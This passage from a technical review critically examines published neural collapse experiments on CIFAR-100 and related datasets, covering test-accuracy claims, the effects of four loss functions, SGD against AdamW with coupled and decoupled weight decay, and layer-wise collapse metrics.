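| CIFAR-100, DenseNet250 | 77.19% | 76.56% | −0.63 |
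| ImageNet, VGG19 | 47.26% | 50.12% | +2.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 65.41% | 64.45% | −0.96 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet201 | 65.04% | 62.38% | −2.66 |

"Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training" concludes that test accuracy keeps improving steadily in the terminal phase. Across the 21 combinations of dataset and network, the median gain is 0.35 percentage points and the mean is 0.50. Accuracy rose in 18 of them, including all 15 on datasets with ten classes.

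The claim is much weaker for datasets with more classes. Three of the six results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are declines, and the average change over the six is −0.09 points. On CIFAR-100 alone, the average is +0.07. The overall mean also depends heavily on STL-10, where two networks gained about three points each. Without STL-10, the mean falls to 0.24.

DenseNet250 was the most accurate of the three CIFAR-100 networks, but it classified 63 fewer test images correctly at the end of the terminal phase than at the start. The selection favoured models that did well in the last epoch, which makes this decline harder to dismiss. If a tenth of the test images had switched between right and wrong over the terminal phase, the standard error of the change would be about 0.32 percentage points, or 32 images. The decline would then be two standard errors, and VGG13's gain about two and a half. ResNet50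 gained two images, a negligible change.

These standard errors cover only the choice of test images. Papyan and colleagues trained one model for each learning rate, so their results can't be used to estimate how much the change would vary across random seeds. The comparison also depends on accuracy at a single epoch. If a network reaches the threshold while its learning rate is still high, the next learning rate cut may raise test accuracy for reasons unrelated to feature geometry.

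Gao and colleagues accept the general claim and explain it through the margins between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores. They prove that, in the unconstrained features model, the smallest margin on the training set grows without limit as cross-entropy approaches zero. They also derive an upper bound on the test error that tightens as the margins grow. In their runs with VGG11, ResNet32 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the smallest margin kept growing as the loss fell.

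The true error can still rise while an upper bound on it falls. Growing margins are also weak evidence of a better classifier, because doubling W and b doubles every margin without changing any prediction. DenseNet250's margins may well have grown while its test accuracy fell. Later experiments directly address whether collapse itself helps with new images.

Papyan and colleagues also tested robustness to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change the network's prediction. For each combination of dataset and network, they used DeepFool on 100 test images to find the smallest alteration that worked, relative to the size of the image. Across all combinations, this minimum grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch with zero training error and the final epoch. The mean is ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the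 increase. Neither figure is specific to CIFAR-100.

### Evidence about causes

The main strength of the experiments is that the metrics moved in the same direction across three quite different architectures and seven datasets, so neural collapse is probably not specific to one network. But the experiments used one basic training recipe per dataset, and within a run the loss, learning rate, feature geometry and test accuracy all change together, so the curves cannot show which of these changes causes another.

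Finding what causes collapse would require pairs of runs that differ in one setting, such as training with or without weight decay, or with a constant learning rate or the usual scheduled reductions. The learning-rate sweep comes closest, because only the initial rate changes. Plotting final NC1 against the initial rate for all 25 VGG13 models would have shown how much collapse on CIFAR-100 depends on it, but the article reports only the best model. Zhou and colleagues later varied the loss, the network's width and the length of training on CIFAR-100.

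The recipe also favours collapse. Zhu and colleagues point out that practitioners usually stop training when validation performance levels off and use strong data augmentation, which adds variation within each class. Both practices make complete collapse less likely. The 2020 curves come from networks that saw the same 50,000 unaltered images 350 times, so they may not describe a CIFAR-100 classifier trained for the best accuracy.

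Papyan and colleagues support the simplex arrangement with a theorem rather than a controlled experiment. They assume that the features of each class scatter around their mean with the same small, normally distributed noise of variance σ² in every direction, and that no class mean is longer than 1. They ask which arrangement of means gives a linear classifier the lowest error rate. As σ shrinks, the error rate falls roughly like exp(−β/σ²), and only a simplex ETF reaches the largest possible β, which is C/(4(C − 1)).

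The theorem shows that the simplex is the best design under these assumptions, but not that SGD moves toward it. Papyan and colleagues leave that question to future research. The simplex's advantage is also small when there are many classes. Perpendicular class means of length 1 have a β of 0.25. The simplex raises this to 0.278 for 10 classes, which is 11% higher, but only to 0.2525 for 100 classes, which is 1% higher.

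## The 2022 runs: a wide residual network, four losses and up to 800 epochs

The 2020 runs on CIFAR-100 all used cross-entropy for 350 epochs. Zhou and colleagues varied the loss, the length of training and the width of the network. They found that all four losses moved the features towards collapse, though at different speeds. They also concluded that the choice of loss hardly affects test accuracy once a network is wide enough and has trained long enough to collapse. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because collapse changes together with width and training length.

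### Networks and recipe

The network was WideResNet50, a ResNet50 with wider layers, at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 times its standard width. The code repository, *nc loss*, includes example commands for training for 100, 200, 400 and 800 epochs and for using three random seeds. A full grid of four losses, four widths and four training lengths would have 64 settings, or 192 runs with three seeds each.

Both the 2020 and the 2022 runs used SGD with momentum 0.9, but the rest of the recipe differed:

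| | 2020 runs | 2022 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 45,000, with 5,000 held out for validation |
| Data augmentation | None | Standard |
| Initial learning rate | Best of 25 | 0.1 |
| Tenfold cuts in learning rate | After 1/3 and 2/3 of the epochs | After 3/7 and 5/7 of the epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | Tuned for each loss, width and length |
| Seeds per setting | 1 | 3 |

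In an 800-epoch run, the learning rate cuts come near epochs 343 and 571. Zhou and colleagues also clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 2. They tuned weight decay for the best accuracy on CIFAR-100, but used one value throughout on CIFAR-10 and miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The article prints that value as 5 × 10⁴, which must mean 5 × 10⁻⁴.

### The four losses

In the table, q is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The last column gives the margin between the correct score and the wrong scores that minimizes the loss for 100 classes, ignoring weight decay. These margins were calculated for this report from the published settings.

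| Loss | Definition | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log q | Unlimited |
| Focal loss | Cross-entropy times (1 − q)³ | Unlimited |
| Label smoothing | Cross-entropy with 10% of the target spread evenly over all classes | 6.8 |
| Mean-squared error | Squared distance of the scores from 15 for the correct class and 0 for the others | 15 |

With label smoothing, the target probabilities are 0.901 for the correct class and 0.001 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by a finite margin of log(0.901/0.001), which is 6.8.

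Clipping the gradient at 2 probably affects mean-squared error most. When all scores are zero, the derivative of this loss with respect to the correct score is −30, compared with −0.99 for cross-entropy, so clipping is likely to shorten many more of the early steps in training with mean-squared error.

### NC1 and NC2 over 800 epochs

Zhou and colleagues followed the metrics over 800 epochs in the network of width 2. Training accuracy approached 100% with every loss. NC1 and NC2, which they compute from the classifier's weight vectors, settled at small values with mean-squared error and apparently with label smoothing. With cross-entropy and focal loss, both metrics were still falling at the last epoch, and focal loss was the slowest. The article lists focal loss in both groups, but the first mention presumably means label smoothing.

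The last 229 epochs account for only 0.6% of the learning rate summed over the run, so the steps were already tiny. The curves for cross-entropy and focal loss were still falling despite this, so these two losses had clearly not reached their limits. The curves for the other two losses were flat, but that may only reflect the tiny steps.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the slower collapse to CIFAR-100 being harder than CIFAR-10, on which all four losses reached small values in 800 epochs. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in the number of images per class, and they tuned weight decay only for CIFAR-100.

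They link the slowness of focal loss to their theory, which rules out bad local minima for this loss only near the optimum. But the theorem is about where training can get stuck, not how fast it moves. A simpler explanation is that focal loss has much smaller gradients than cross-entropy late in training, when nearly all the images have a correct-class probability of at least 0.9. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is 2.6 times smaller than with cross-entropy. At 0.9, it is 260 times smaller.

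A set of 100 random weight vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a weight-based NC2 of about 0.24, so a value near 0.2 at the end of training would be weak evidence that the weights form a simplex.

Binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, also appears to speed up collapse. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, the metrics fell faster with binary cross-entropy than with cross-entropy in most cases.

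### Width and training length

NC1 was about 1,000 times smaller at width 2 after 800 epochs than at width 0.25 after 100. If the spacing between class means stayed the same, a drop that large would bring features about 32 times closer to their class mean in the directions that NC1 measures. Zhou and colleagues report a similar ratio on CIFAR-10.

This comparison changes both width and training length by a factor of eight, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because at the late 1/√t rate of the idealised central path, training eight times as long would reduce NC1 only 2.8-fold. Either width accounts for much of the difference, or the short runs ended before the slow late phase began.

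Part of the width effect could also come from the formula for NC1. Zhou and colleagues do not report the feature width p. In PyTorch's wide ResNet50, only the layers inside the blocks are wider, and p stays at 2,048. If Zhou and colleagues' multiplier also scaled the last layer's features, p would range from 512 to 4,096. Over that range, NC1 would fall eightfold for features with equal noise in every coordinate, even if the ratio of total within-class spread to between-class spread stayed the same.

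### Test accuracy

On CIFAR-100, wider networks and longer training improved test accuracy in most cases. The four losses differed more at width 0.25 and 100 epochs than at width 2 and 800 epochs, where small differences remained. Zhou and colleagues guess that the network was still too small, or the training too short, for every loss to reach full collapse.

The article's text gives the gap between losses only for other datasets, such as CIFAR-10, where the largest difference was 1.037 percentage points in the smallest setting and 0.36 in the largest. If single runs varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best and worst of four equally good losses, each averaged over three seeds, would typically differ by about 0.36 points. A typical difference of 1.037 points would require a standard deviation of nearly 0.9.

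The text also lists individual accuracies for miniImageNet. Zhou and colleagues used a WideResNet18 there and averaged three runs:

| Loss | Width 0.25, 100 epochs | Width 2, 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.95% | 79.30% |
| Mean-squared error | 69.15% | 79.62% |
| Focal loss | 70.20% | 79.32% |
| Label smoothing | 70.40% | 80.20% |
| Gap between best and worst | 2.80 points | 0.90 points |

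Average accuracy rose by 9.2 points from the small setting to the large one, about ten times the gap that remained between the losses. Cross-entropy went from being the best loss in the small setting to the worst in the large one.

### Does collapse make the losses perform alike?

Zhou and colleagues argue that different losses lead to nearly the same test accuracy when the network is large and training is long. They think other researchers found advantages for particular losses because training stopped before collapse. If so, the choice of loss matters mainly when the network is small or computing time is limited.

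The experiments support the practical half of this claim, that losses differ less in large networks after long training. But they do not show that collapse is the reason, because the more collapsed networks were also wider and had trained for longer. Either change could bring the losses closer together for reasons other than collapse. For example, a narrow network may not have fitted all its training images after 100 epochs, and some losses may fit the remaining images faster than others.

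Fewer errors leave less room for differences, but this does not explain the whole pattern. On miniImageNet, the gap fell from 9.5% to 4.4% of the average test error, so it shrank faster than the error.

On CIFAR-100, weight decay was tuned for each loss, which probably made the losses look more alike in every setting. Weight decay also affects collapse directly, so two settings can differ in NC1 partly because of the weight decay chosen for each. But the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and miniImageNet, where weight decay was fixed, so tuning is unlikely to have created it.

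For the CIFAR datasets, the reported test accuracies are from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which is not necessarily the last epoch. A network's reported accuracy may therefore be from an epoch before its NC1 reached its lowest value.

In a simpler comparison, the losses gave less similar results. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs without augmentation. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 for both cross-entropy and label smoothing, which spread 5% of the target over the classes. With label smoothing, NC1 and NC2 fell faster and ended lower than with cross-entropy, and the test error was lower. Their NC2 uses the product of the weights and the class means, so its values are not comparable with the weight-based NC2 of Zhou and colleagues.

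Zhou and colleagues could reply that the networks trained with cross-entropy had not fully collapsed, as in their own runs. But if any remaining difference in accuracy counts as a sign of incomplete collapse, no experiment can contradict the claim. A fair test would set thresholds for NC1 and NC2 in advance, continue each run until it met them, and then compare test accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of label smoothing while keeping the network and the number of epochs fixed. NC1, NC2 and test error were all worst at very small and very large amounts of smoothing and changed little between 2% and 80%. This is better evidence of a link between collapse and accuracy than the grid provides, because the two moved together at constant width and training length, although smoothing could still affect each separately.

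They suggest that label smoothing generalises better because it favours NC2 over NC1. At the same NC1, their networks had a lower NC2 with label smoothing than with cross-entropy. The gradients make this plausible. Suppose a network gives an otter photograph a one-in-a-million probability of being a skyscraper. Cross-entropy then barely pushes the skyscraper score down. Label smoothing, with a target of 0.0005 for that class, pushes the score up about 500 times as strongly, which makes the wrong scores more equal.

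In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, label smoothing produced both the lower NC1 and the lower test error. This result does not support their argument that too much NC1 collapse harms generalisation.

Losses that give similar accuracy can still differ in calibration and transfer. Guo and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it was 9.89% with cross-entropy and 6.73% with label smoothing. After they rescaled the scores to correct overconfidence, cross-entropy had the lower error, at 5.56% against 6.52%. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that cross-entropy and mean-squared error both induce collapse, but that features learned with mean-squared error did 17.71 percentage points worse on other datasets. Zhou and colleagues limit their claim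 to ordinary test accuracy and leave transfer and robustness to later work.

### NC4

Neither group measured NC4. Zhou and colleagues list the nearest-class-mean rule among the properties of collapse but track only the first three, and Guo and colleagues leave it out because it follows from the others. This holds when collapse is exact, but the cross-entropy runs had not reached that point. Measuring NC4 on the test images across the grid would have shown whether the losses that differed most in accuracy also differed in how closely the trained networks' decision boundaries matched the nearest-class-mean rule.

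## The 2025 runs: SGD against AdamW over 100 epochs

*BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* reports that in 100-epoch runs on CIFAR-100, NC1, NC2 and NC3 approach zero with AdamW but not with SGD. Zhao and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion on easier datasets, arguing that AdamW's decoupled weight decay prevents full collapse. The two results are compatible because the CIFAR-100 runs with AdamW almost certainly used coupled penalties, and most of the SGD runs had not fitted their training images.

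### Accuracy after 100 epochs

The 2025 experiment trained ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with ordinary and binary cross-entropy, using SGD and AdamW for each combination. All 12 runs used batches of 128 and no data augmentation. SGD's learning rate started at 0.01 and fell in steps, while AdamW's started at 0.001 and fell smoothly along a cosine curve. The runs penalised only the last-layer weights, biases and features, each with a strength of 0.0005, and applied no weight decay to the rest of the network. This copies the objective of the unconstrained features model.

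The article plots NC1 to NC3 without giving their final values and does not measure NC4. It tabulates accuracies and class scores. Under full collapse, every wrong class gets the same score, so the last column would be zero.

| Network | Optimiser | Loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Standard deviation of wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | Cross-entropy | 99.95% | 34.6% | 1.39 |
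| ResNet18 | SGD | Binary | 99.98% | 42.1% | 1.27 |
| ResNet18 | AdamW | Cross-entropy | 99.98% | 56.6% | 0.26 |
| ResNet18 | AdamW | Binary | 99.98% | 60.5% | 0.04 |
| ResNet50 | SGD | Cross-entropy | 2.52% | 2.5% | 11.48 |
| ResNet50 | SGD | Binary | 7.67% | 7.2% | 29.84 |
| ResNet50 | AdamW | Cross-entropy | 99.83% | 55.5% | 0.19 |
| ResNet50 | AdamW | Binary | 99.77% | 53.6% | 1.20 |
| DenseNet121 | SGD | Cross-entropy | 99.15% | 37.5% | 1.63 |
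| DenseNet121 | SGD | Binary | 99.38% | 39.9% | 2.60 |
| DenseNet121 | AdamW | Cross-entropy | 99.80% | 50.3% | 0.44 |
| DenseNet121 | AdamW | Binary | 99.98% | 52.4% | 0.72 |

With SGD, only ResNet18 fitted the training set. It reached 99.98% accuracy with the binary loss, which is the highest possible because CIFAR-100 contains duplicate images with conflicting labels. DenseNet121 misclassified 425 and 310 training images in its two runs, so it missed the 99.9% threshold for the terminal phase. ResNet50 learned almost nothing. The evidence that SGD can fit CIFAR-100 without neural collapse therefore comes from two ResNet18 runs, which may have had little training time left after fitting the images.

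The article counts all the SGD networks on CIFAR-100 as failures of neural collapse and notes that the standard deviations of the scores in failed runs are usually above 0.5. By that rule of thumb, two of the AdamW runs, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with the binary loss, would also count as failures.

The training recipe is a more likely cause of the SGD failures than SGD itself. Papyan and colleagues also trained three networks with SGD and no augmentation, and these reached test accuracies of 64% to 77%, far above the 35% to 42% of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 here. In a separate set of runs, the 2025 article reports 71.6% for ResNet50 with SGD and cross-entropy, using the same initial learning rate of 0.01 and the same 100 epochs. Those runs applied weight decay to every weight and used random crops and flips, so the learning rate alone cannot explain why ResNet50 failed here.

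AdamW also has an advantage in short runs. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient, which becomes tiny once a network fits the training images. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it can keep changing the weights at a useful rate. This probably explains part of the gap, although the two optimisers also followed different learning-rate schedules.

### The binary loss

The article attributes the metrics' faster fall with the binary loss to the gradients. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between an image's scores, so two otter photographs with very different otter scores get the same push if the network gives both a 90% probability of being an otter. The binary loss depends on the score itself. It pushes a correct-class score of 2 upwards about 48 times as strongly as a score of 6, which brings the scores of a class closer together.

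A faster start did not always lead to more uniform wrong scores at the end of training. In the AdamW runs, the binary loss gave the more uniform scores for ResNet18, where their spread was 0.5% of the margin between the average correct and average wrong score, compared with 3.4% for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy gave the more uniform scores for ResNet50 (2.6%, compared with 12% for the binary loss) and DenseNet121 (5.3%, compared with 7.2%).

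### How the type of weight decay changes the result

With SGD, coupled and decoupled weight decay differ mainly in how quickly they shrink the weights. With optimisers that rescale each step, they can lead to different final weights. Zhao and colleagues show this for sign gradient descent, a simplified relative of Adam and AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient entry:

coupled: W ← W − η · sign(gradient + λW)

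decoupled: W ← W − η · (sign(gradient) + λW).

They fix the features at a perfect simplex ETF, with one feature per class, and train only W with cross-entropy. Each column of W then has one weight per class, and the column's sum changes as follows.

1. The cross-entropy gradient of a column always sums to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the one-hot target both sum to 1. Here it has one large negative entry and C − 1 small positive ones.
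2. SGD subtracts this gradient, which leaves the column's sum unchanged. Weight decay then shrinks the sum towards zero.
3. Taking signs discards the sizes of the entries. With 100 classes, one weight rises by η and 99 fall by η, so the sum changes by −98η at each step.
4. Decoupled decay does not affect the signs. The sum keeps drifting until the shrinkage balances the drift, at −98/λ.
5. Coupled decay enters before the sign is taken. Once λW outweighs the small gradient entries, it reverses their steps. With a suitably falling learning rate, the column's sum returns to zero.

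With 10 classes, the drift in step 3 is only −8η, so this mechanism should be stronger on CIFAR-100 than on the datasets Zhao and colleagues used.

Their extra metric, NC0, measures this drift. It is the length of the sum of the classifier's weight vectors, divided by the feature width p. Centred class means always sum to zero, so weight vectors that line up with them, as NC3 requires, must also sum to zero. A sum that stays large relative to the weights therefore rules out NC3. A sum of zero does not establish NC3, because many irregular arrangements also sum to zero.

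For SGD with cross-entropy, Zhao and colleagues prove that NC0 decays exponentially in any network with a linear last layer. Decoupled decay multiplies the summed vector by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, the sum takes about 355 CIFAR-100 epochs to halve. With coupled decay and momentum 0.9, it takes about 35 epochs.

The result for sign gradient descent starts from perfectly collapsed features, so it shows how NC3 can fail when NC1 and NC2 already hold. It doesn't show that AdamW stops the features from collapsing.

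### Partial collapse

The experiments show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues did 3,888 runs across six optimisers. The table gives the run with the lowest NC3 for each of four optimisers, all with ResNet9 on FashionMNIST.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGD | Decoupled | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
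| Adam | Coupled | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW has the lowest NC2 and ties for the lowest NC1, but its NC3 is about three times Adam's, and its NC0 grew during training. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. They also apply the term to the results of *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, which reported collapse under AdamW with NC3 values of around 0.5.

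The failure of NC3 may be less serious than it looks. An NC3 of 0.49 corresponds to a cosine of 0.88 between W and the matrix of centred class means. Adding the same vector to every weight vector would produce this value if the added part made up 23% of W's squared length, and it would change neither the predictions nor the cross-entropy loss.

Two observations support this explanation. The smallest singular value of W should tend to zero when the weight vectors sum to zero, but it grew with AdamW. Across 399 ResNet9 runs on FashionMNIST, NC0 accounted for 73% of the variation in NC3. Subtracting the average weight vector before computing NC3 would test the explanation directly.

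Zhao and colleagues also varied the type of decay within one optimiser. They trained ResNet9 on MNIST with a total weight decay of 0.0005 and moved it gradually from the decoupled to the coupled form. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. However, the same λ can shrink the weights by different amounts in the two forms. At an initial learning rate of 0.001, decoupled decay of 0.0005 would shrink them by less than 2% over a 200-epoch run on the published schedule. The experiment may therefore have changed the strength of the decay as well as its type.

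The main runs partly address this objection because they include AdamW with λ as high as 10. The best AdamW run in the table used λ = 5. Stronger decay reduced NC1 and NC2 to low values but did not bring NC3 down to the level reached with the other optimisers.

Some weight decay seems necessary in practice with SGD too. Without it, a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST still had an NC1 of about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs, compared with about 0.02 after 200 epochs in the best run with decay.

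### Reading the metrics relative to initialisation

Besides the value at initialisation, their baseline for no collapse, Zhao and colleagues use a lower reference point. This is the smallest value in any of their runs, which represents the strongest collapse they could reach. They then describe results by degree. In one comparison of optimisers on FashionMNIST, the final values and the changes from initialisation were:

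| Optimiser | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.29 (−63.0%) | 0.35 (−75.1%) |
| SGD, decoupled | 0.26 (−96.3%) | 0.46 (−42.4%) | 0.80 (−43.5%) |
| Adam | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 (−63.9%) | 0.29 (−79.5%) |
| AdamW | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.54 (−32.4%) | 0.78 (−45.2%) |

The percentages help show how large the changes in NC2 and NC3 are, but they obscure differences in NC1. AdamW reduced NC1 by 97.2% and SGD by 99.3%, but AdamW's remaining NC1 is four times SGD's. The ratio between two final values is more informative for NC1.

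The lower reference point also depends on the range of settings the researchers tried. With settings outside this comparison, SGD with decoupled decay reached an NC3 of 0.10, while AdamW's NC3 stayed at 0.49 or above. In this comparison alone, the two look equally far from NC3, which would have suggested that decoupled decay harms both optimisers equally.

To check whether 200 epochs were too few, Zhao and colleagues also trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST for 2,000 epochs. NC1 and NC2 improved with AdamW at some weight decay strengths, but NC0 and NC3 barely changed. The 2025 CIFAR-100 article has no comparable reference values, only curves, some of which approach zero.

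### Which type of decay the CIFAR-100 runs used

AdamW's built-in weight decay acts on a network's parameters, so a penalty on features, which are not parameters, has to be part of the loss. The objective in the 2025 article includes penalties on features, weights and biases, which suggests that all three were coupled (applied through the gradient of the loss), even in the AdamW runs.

The final scores support this. The following calculation assumes coupled penalties and asks where cross-entropy training should end.

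1. Each step sees a batch of 128 images, so the feature penalty covers 128 features rather than all 50,000.
2. With this change, the optimum of the unconstrained features model gives the wrong classes a total probability of 99 × 0.0005 × √(128/100), or 0.056.
3. This corresponds to a margin of 7.42 between the correct score and each wrong one, and a squared length of 831 for W.

| Cross-entropy run | Margin | Squared length of W |
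|---|---|---|
| Predicted optimum | 7.42 | 831 |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 7.59 | 846 |
| ResNet50, AdamW | 7.47 | 838 |
| DenseNet121, AdamW | 8.18 | 901 |
| ResNet18, SGD | 8.45 | 954 |
| DenseNet121, SGD | 8.53 | 894 |

The two ResNets trained with AdamW ended within about 2% of the prediction. The same formula matches the article's AdamW runs on MNIST to within about 1% for batch sizes from 16 to 2,048. Decoupled decay of this strength would have shrunk W by only about 1% over the 100 epochs, far too little to keep it at the predicted length.

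These runs therefore correspond to what Zhao and colleagues call Adam with coupled decay, and under their theory such networks can collapse. The weight vectors also show no sign of the drift that decoupled decay would cause. The average of an image's 100 scores, before biases, is the inner product of its feature with the average weight vector. For ResNet18 with AdamW and cross-entropy, the mean of this average over the training set is 0.0005. This is only a partial check, because it covers a single direction in feature space and the value would also be small if the average feature were short.

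With the binary loss, the same average is −5.6 for AdamW and −6.5 for SGD, so the weight vectors share a large component with either optimiser. This happens because the gradients of the binary loss need not sum to zero across classes. The article's NC2 subtracts the average weight vector, so it does not measure this component. Its version of NC3, which uses the product of the weights and the centred class means, can miss it too. The binary-loss curves can therefore approach zero in networks that are not fully collapsed by the NC0 criterion.

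This resolves the apparent conflict over AdamW, but it doesn't show how standard AdamW affects neural collapse on CIFAR-100. The 2025 article used standard AdamW in separate accuracy runs, with decoupled weight decay of 0.05 on all parameters, but it doesn't report NC1, NC2 or NC3 for those networks. The best of them, a ResNet50, reached 78.6% test accuracy. It was trained with random crops and flips, and with Mixup and CutMix, two methods that blend training images.

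The nearest evidence from a dataset with many classes comes from a ResNet50 that Zhao and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They found that AdamW did not reach full collapse there either.

### Cross-entropy with Adam for 600 epochs

Coupled weight decay does not guarantee a quick collapse. Rupa's 600-epoch run used cross-entropy and Adam with coupled decay, yet NC1 never fell below 0.076. NC1 stayed between 0.08 and 0.13 for most of the run and ended at 0.114.

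This is one run of a network with five hidden layers on MNIST, not CIFAR-100. Rupa's NC1 is the trace ratio, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), so the standard metric might have fallen further. When Rupa switched to mean-squared error after 200 epochs instead, the ratio fell below 0.01 by about epoch 310.

Rupa also tried the two-stage recipe on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-20 with three optimiser configurations, but none produced a valid collapse. The switch to mean-squared error disrupted the features learned in the first stage. Rupa attributes this to a poor match between the recipe and one-hot targets for 100 classes. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their CIFAR-100 runs by using a target of 15 for the correct class.

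The network's width may be another reason. The standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR images has 64 last-layer features, but a simplex ETF for 100 classes needs at least 99. A linear classifier on 64 features also cannot give all 100 class means their one-hot scores, so some error would remain no matter how long training lasted.

### Transformers and other recent designs

*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* includes 200-epoch CIFAR-100 runs with a ResNet50 and with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The paper tracks the distance between each training feature and the weight vector of its class, after scaling both to length 1. This measure is related to NC3. The paper does not plot NC1, NC2 or NC4 for these runs.

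The article describes this distance as converging to zero, but the plotted curves stay well above zero. The lowest label on the vertical axis is 0.6 for ResNet50 (an angle of 35°) and 1.0 for the transformer (60°). Part of the remaining distance may arise because the measure does not subtract the global mean from the features, so even a fully collapsed network could have a positive distance. The curves show that features and weights became better aligned, but they are weak evidence of full collapse in the transformer.

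Results for transformers on easier datasets are mixed. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that Adam and AdamW differed less than in their other networks. With both optimisers, NC0 rose and then fell as weight decay increased, and NC3 was lowest at intermediate strengths. They kept every run with at least 50% training accuracy, so some of these networks may have been far from the terminal phase.

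Rupa trained a transformer on MNIST with AdamW, switching from cross-entropy to mean-squared error. The trace ratio levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021, and the cosines differed from −1/(C−1) by about 0.05 on average. Low NC1 and NC2 values with AdamW would fit partial collapse, but Rupa gives no NC3 for this network. The loss also matters, because under mean-squared error a vector shared by all the weight vectors changes the scores and usually raises the loss, so it cannot drift as freely as under cross-entropy.

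*Neural Collapse in Quantized Neural Networks*, a student project report by Regely, describes collapse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in several networks, mainly variants of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows features from transformers. Collapse occurred only in larger models with carefully tuned learning-rate schedules. Regely trained without data augmentation or any regularisation, including weight penalties, so the result seems to conflict with the finding that weight decay is necessary in practice. But the report gives no CIFAR-100 values, so readers cannot tell whether these networks collapsed as far as those trained with weight decay.

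## The layer-by-layer runs of 2023 and 2026

The CIFAR-100 runs described so far measured collapse only at the end of the network. Parker and colleagues in 2023 and Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto in 2026 measured it in every hidden layer, on the training images and with nearly the same recipe. Parker and colleagues found no significant fall in NC1 on CIFAR-100, whereas Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto report that it fell about 37,000-fold in the last hidden layer.

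### How the 2023 study measured each layer

Parker and colleagues trained VGG11, ResNet18 and a six-layer perceptron (fully connected layers with 4,096 units each) on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All runs used mean-squared error, SGD with momentum 0.9, a weight decay of 10⁻⁵ and no data augmentation. The learning rate followed a one-cycle schedule, which raises the rate to a peak and then lowers it to almost zero.

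At several points in training, they froze the network, passed the training images through it and recorded each layer's output after the activation function. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small maps, which they flattened into one vector. In the first layer of a standard VGG11, that vector has 65,536 entries for a CIFAR image.

They then treated these vectors as last-layer features. For each layer, they computed NC1 with the pseudo-inverse formula. For NC2, they computed the variation in the lengths of the centred class means and the average distance of the cosines between them from −1/(C−1). For NC4, they compared the layer's nearest-class-mean predictions with the network's final predictions.

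### How the metrics change with depth

On most datasets, NC1 fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off. Parker and colleagues conclude that the early layers do most of the grouping of images by class. NC2 kept improving through the whole network, and the angles improved more consistently than the lengths. NC4 also fell and then levelled off, but later than NC1. They attribute this delay to the deeper layers continuing to separate the class means. Networks with other activation functions (tanh and LeakyReLU) behaved largely the same way.

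The NC2 pattern is more convincing than it may look because the deeper layers of VGG11 and ResNet18 scored better on the angle measure despite being narrower. Random directions have smaller cosines in wider layers, which should give the very wide early layers an advantage.

Other studies agree that collapse increases with depth, but not on which layers contribute most. *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues, 2023) looked for the first layer in which within-class variance makes up less than about 20% of the total. In networks that had collapsed at the last layer, every layer after that first one was also below the threshold. This threshold is a much weaker criterion than an NC1 near zero, and the paper did not test CIFAR-100.

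Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) included CIFAR-100 in *Are all layers created equal*. They measured NC1 by the CDNV, the pairwise measure that needs no pseudo-inverse, apparently on test images. In ResNets and in Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, the features of each class became more compact with depth, and the final layers contributed most. In the larger ResNets, compactness also plateaued in the middle layers. The extra layers added little accuracy on CIFAR-100, where ResNet50 reached 75.91% and ResNet152 reached 76.01%.

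Their result seems to contradict the early-layer pattern of Parker and colleagues, but part of the difference may depend on whether the curves are read on a linear or logarithmic axis. If each layer reduces NC1 tenfold, from 10 to 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the first step accounts for 90% of the absolute reduction, so the later layers look flat on a linear axis, while a logarithmic axis shows equal steps.

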